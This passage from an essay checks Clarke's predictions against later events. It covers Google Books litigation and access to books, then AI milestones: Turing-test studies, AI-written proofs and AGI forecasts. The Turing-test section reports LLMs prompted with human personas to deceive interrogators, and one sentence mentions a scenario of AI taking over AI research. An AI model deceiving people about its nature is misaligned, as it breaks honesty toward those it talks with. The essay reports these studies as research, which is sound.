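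Google did not ask copyright owners for permission. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, sued in 2005, as did five publishers. In 2008 the two sides agreed on a settlement that would have created something close to Clarke's library, at least in the United States. Google would have paid $125 million and sold online access to millions of out-of-print books, with free access at terminals in public libraries. Judge Denny Chin rejected the agreement in 2011. He objected that it would let Google sell the work of authors who had never come forward, and would give the company an advantage no competitor could match.

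Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning itself was legal, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The judges accepted it because Google showed readers only "snippets" of books in copyright, each about an eighth of a page. Google also permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten. Researchers working for the authors searched for weeks and could assemble no more than about 16 per cent of a book.

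Another court decision made the limit clearer. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned printed books and lent the scans, normally to one reader at a time for each copy it held. Four publishers sued in 2020. The Archive lost in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024, and withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending. So an American library may scan a whole copyrighted book to let people search it, but generally can't let the public read the scan without permission.

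### How much can people search, and how much can they read?

In 2010 Google estimated that the world contained about 130 million different books. In 2019 it said it had scanned more than 40 million, which would make about 31 per cent of the world's books searchable. The true share is probably lower, because publishers have released millions of new titles since 2010 and Google may have scanned some books more than once.

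The share that anyone can read for free is much smaller. HathiTrust, a partnership of research libraries that keeps many of the same scans, holds about 18 million volumes and can open roughly 7 million to readers in the United States. That is about 5 per cent of Google's estimate of 130 million books. Other collections would add to this, but many of their books overlap with HathiTrust's.

Clarke didn't say his library would be free, so books for sale should count too. His own example, the current best seller, became available within the chart's ten-year span. Amazon launched the Kindle in 2007, and its owners could buy a new book and start reading within a minute. The largest gap is in books still in copyright but no longer on sale. By an estimate often quoted during the Google case, these made up about 70 per cent of all books.

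On the lenient reading, the global library arrived with the public web in 1991, because people in any country with a connection could then read documents on a shared network. The date error is −9 to −19 years, depending on where in the 2000–2010 gap the entry belongs. Project Gutenberg began twenty years earlier, but its first readers were a few people at institutions on an American research network, so it was hardly global.

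Read strictly, Clarke's global library still hasn't arrived. He promised all printed knowledge to anyone on Earth, but as of December 2026 most printed books can't be read online for free or bought as e-books. About a quarter of the world's people were still offline in 2025. The date error is therefore already more than +16 years, or more than +26 if he meant 2000.

The obstacle for people who are offline is mostly economic, while the obstacle to putting the books online is mainly legal. Google had the machines and the money to scan them, and the 2008 settlement shows that it was willing to sell access. Clarke expected indexing to be the hard part and assumed that readers could see any page once a computer had found it. Google has indexed tens of millions of books, but for most of them the law allows readers to see only a few lines at a time.

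## Did artificial intelligence arrive on time, and will machines surpass people before 2080?

The name "artificial intelligence" is older than Clarke's book. John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program called the Logic Theorist that could prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who programmed it. His result is a more direct answer to the argument about programmers than anything in Clarke's chapter.

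On the lenient reading, artificial intelligence arrived in 1956. The chart date is between 1990 and 2000, so the date error is −34 to −44 years. But 1956 was six years before the book, and Clarke had a low opinion of the computers of the day, so he must have expected something much better.

### What existed in the 1990s

By 1990 many companies were using expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation had used one since 1980 to work out which parts each computer order needed. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. These programs were useful or impressive, but each did only one job, and Deep Blue could not have discussed the match it won.

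Few people at the chart's date thought Clarke's hopes had come true. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) found the computers of the time nowhere near HAL, because none could answer a wide range of questions in "perfect idiomatic English". The magazine joked that a student could probably still earn a doctorate by building a robot that loaded a dishwasher.

The article covered a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in October 2000, which Clarke joined by video. Simon, who also spoke, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, which makes Clarke's date look cautious. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected machines as intelligent as people by 2030. Raj Reddy, who founded the university's Robotics Institute, doubted that society would spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since spent far more than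 that on AI, though mostly on software in data centres.

Computers in the 1990s were also too slow, if a brain is the right comparison. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a 1995 talk on Carnegie Mellon's website, estimated that imitating a whole brain would take ten thousand supercomputers or a million personal computers. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, one supercomputer would be enough by about 2022 and one personal computer by about 2035. The estimate is rough, but it suggests Clarke was decades too early, even if someone had known what program to run.

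### Turing's game in 2025

Turing's game is the test for the demanding reading. *Understanding Is a Process*, a paper about testing what machines understand, reports that Turing expected a machine to pass by 2000, the later end of the chart's range. His standard was modest, since he expected only that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questions.

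*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first convincing pass in the form Turing described. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen. Both tried to seem human. After five minutes at most, the interrogator had to decide which was the person. The players were 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogator and as the human partner. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which were typically only eight messages long.

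The programs were mostly large language models, neural networks that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. The researchers told some of them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. As a check, the researchers included ELIZA, the 1960s program whose imitation of a psychiatrist had not impressed Clarke.

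*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) also reports a longer version in which 205 more online workers played for fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program as the human. Interrogators guessing at random would choose it 50% of the time.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
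|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing the character | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups that played five-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games when it played the character. Without the character, they chose it in only 36% of games. That still meets Turing's own standard, but interrogators correctly identified the person in most of those games.

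### Does winning the game count as thinking?

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that the design made the game too easy for the programs. The conversations were short, nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and players who kept switching roles may have become confused. Almost a quarter of the interrogators' verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which suggests that some people weren't trying very hard.

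Rahimov and his colleagues ran their own version, in which the interrogator and the human partner both earned a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly. Interrogators identified the program in 22 of 31 games, even though it had instructions to act like a person. In a two-minute chat with no human for comparison, 23 of 41 people mistook the same program for a human, so the format matters a lot. But the program was a version of Llama with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while the one Jones and Bergen used has 405 billion, so the small model's failure is poor evidence that a large one would fail too.

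The same paper describes two tests of GPT-4 models. Interrogators identified the program 97% of the time in one, which had no time limit, and in nine games out of ten in the other. Those models were older, and Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games show that newer ones can pass as human for longer. An hour-long test with expert interrogators and a prize for being right could still turn out differently.

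Other critics accept the result but doubt that it has much to do with intelligence. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges* cites Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks the test reflects human assumptions more than it measures intelligence. Bergen partly agrees, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

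The games support this view. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a partner was human. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge whether or not it was told to play a character, but it won about twice as often when it was. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't explain everything, since a program has to seem more human than a real person to win. This reply is only half convincing, because nobody had told the real people to play a likeable teenager.

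Clarke's version of the game would also be harder for the machine. His electronic companion had to fool callers who might know its owner well, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators were typing to strangers. The students among those interrogators were harder to fool than the online workers, possibly because they could ask about life on campus, and a friend of the owner could ask much better questions.

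### How late was artificial intelligence?

If the 2025 result counts, artificial intelligence on the demanding reading arrived 25 to 35 years later than Clarke's chart predicted. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* points out that Turing's forecast also came true 25 years late.

By Scientific American's standard, coherent answers to all sorts of questions in good English, the arrival of artificial intelligence could be dated to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. That gives an error of +22 to +32 years. Someone who believes that no machine thinks yet would say the entry was still unfulfilled in December 2026, so the error is already more than +26 years, or more than +36 if Clarke meant 1990. The choice of test therefore makes little difference, and Clarke was at least two decades too early by any standard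 close to the one in his chapter. His most accurate date was 2020, from the mock history that Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* reprints in part.

### What would it take to exceed human intelligence?

"Machine intelligence exceeds ours" could mean that machines are better than people at particular tasks, that they are better at nearly all mental work, or that they are, as Clarke put it, "much more intelligent than their builders".

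Being better at particular tasks is too easy a test of whether machines have surpassed people. Computers beat people at arithmetic before Clarke wrote the book, and Deep Blue's victory came 83 years before 2080. The tasks now include some of the hardest intellectual work that people do.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work.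 The dispute is about how much of the idea came from the machines, not whether the proof is right.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but the determinant can be calculated quickly. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

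People had posed both problems, however, so neither proof shows whether a machine can invent its own conjectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that a machine with general intelligence should be able to do that too. In an earlier interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system could invent the game of Go instead of just playing it well.

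Medicine provides evidence from more ordinary professional work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%, although the doctors could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. But a real patient with a very unusual illness would probably see a specialist, and a simulated patient doesn't have to be examined or persuaded to answer.

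Machines have matched the best people at forecasting but have not surpassed them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

The models' clearest weakness is judging research. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it. The test is small, and the experts' choices are opinions. Still, the models of 2026 had improved greatly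 at mathematics but not at judging research.

In December 2026, machines were not yet better than people at nearly all mental work, and they were even further from being "much more intelligent than their builders". AI researchers build these systems, and a machine far more intelligent than those researchers should choose between research proposals in their field at least as well as they do.

### What do forecasters expect?

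Most current forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but forecasters use the term for quite different things. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI can do everything people can, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. On 25 November 2026, he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

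Minimal AGI would match ordinary people, so it belongs with the chart's entry for artificial intelligence. Full AGI is closer to the entry for 2080, because a machine with every human ability, working at a computer's speed, would outdo any individual person at most mental work.

Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, after saying three to five earlier that year. He proposes testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Kanchwala also mentions Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who forecast in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all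 tasks" within two or three years. This is almost the same milestone as surpassing people at nearly all mental work.

Hassabis and Amodei run companies that sell AI, so they have reasons to sound optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more independent. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass the best people at every mental task. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, says Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026 because progress in the real world had been slower than he expected. He made that change before the year's mathematical proofs.

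Stronger sceptics tend to doubt current methods. Voss cites a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Neither claim implies a date after 2080, since researchers have more than fifty years to find other methods if the current ones fail.

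A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a later date, from a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. But Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey in 2023, also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2047. The two questions sound nearly the same, yet the answers are 69 years apart and fall on opposite sides of Clarke's date, which makes it hard to take either figure very seriously.

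| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Compared with 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | better than almost all people at almost all tasks | 2027–2028 | 52–53 years early |
| Legg, November 2026 | minimal AGI | before 2028 (65% chance) | at least 52 years early |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | full range of human mental abilities | 2028–2029 | 51–52 years early |
| Legg, if minimal AGI arrives around 2028 | full AGI | 2031–2034 | 46–49 years early |
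| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AGI | 2034 | 46 years early |
| Researchers, 2023 | every task done better and more cheaply | 2047 | 33 years early |
| Researchers, 2023 | all jobs automated | 2116 | 36 years late |

If the entry belongs just after 2070 on the chart, the early dates are closer to it by up to ten years, and the late one is further from it by up to ten years.

The machines that Simon predicted by 1985 and Clarke by 2001 did not arrive on time, which is a reason for caution. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and professional-level forecasters even less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's forecast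 in the same proportion would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, still at least 45 years before Clarke's date of 2080.

### Can the 2080 entry be scored yet?

As of December 2026, the 2080 entry is an open forecast with 54 years left. Nobody can call it late until 2080 has passed. If machines surpass people before then, the forecast will have missed only if Clarke meant "around 2080" and not "by 2080".

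The best standard for judging whether machines have surpassed people is whether they do nearly all mental work better. Clarke's label requires only that machine intelligence "exceeds ours", not the enormous lead he describes in his chapter. But a machine that is better than people at mathematics and worse at judging research would not have the versatility he expected. If machines reach that standard in the early 2030s, the date error will be close to −50 years, larger than the error for artificial intelligence and in the opposite direction.
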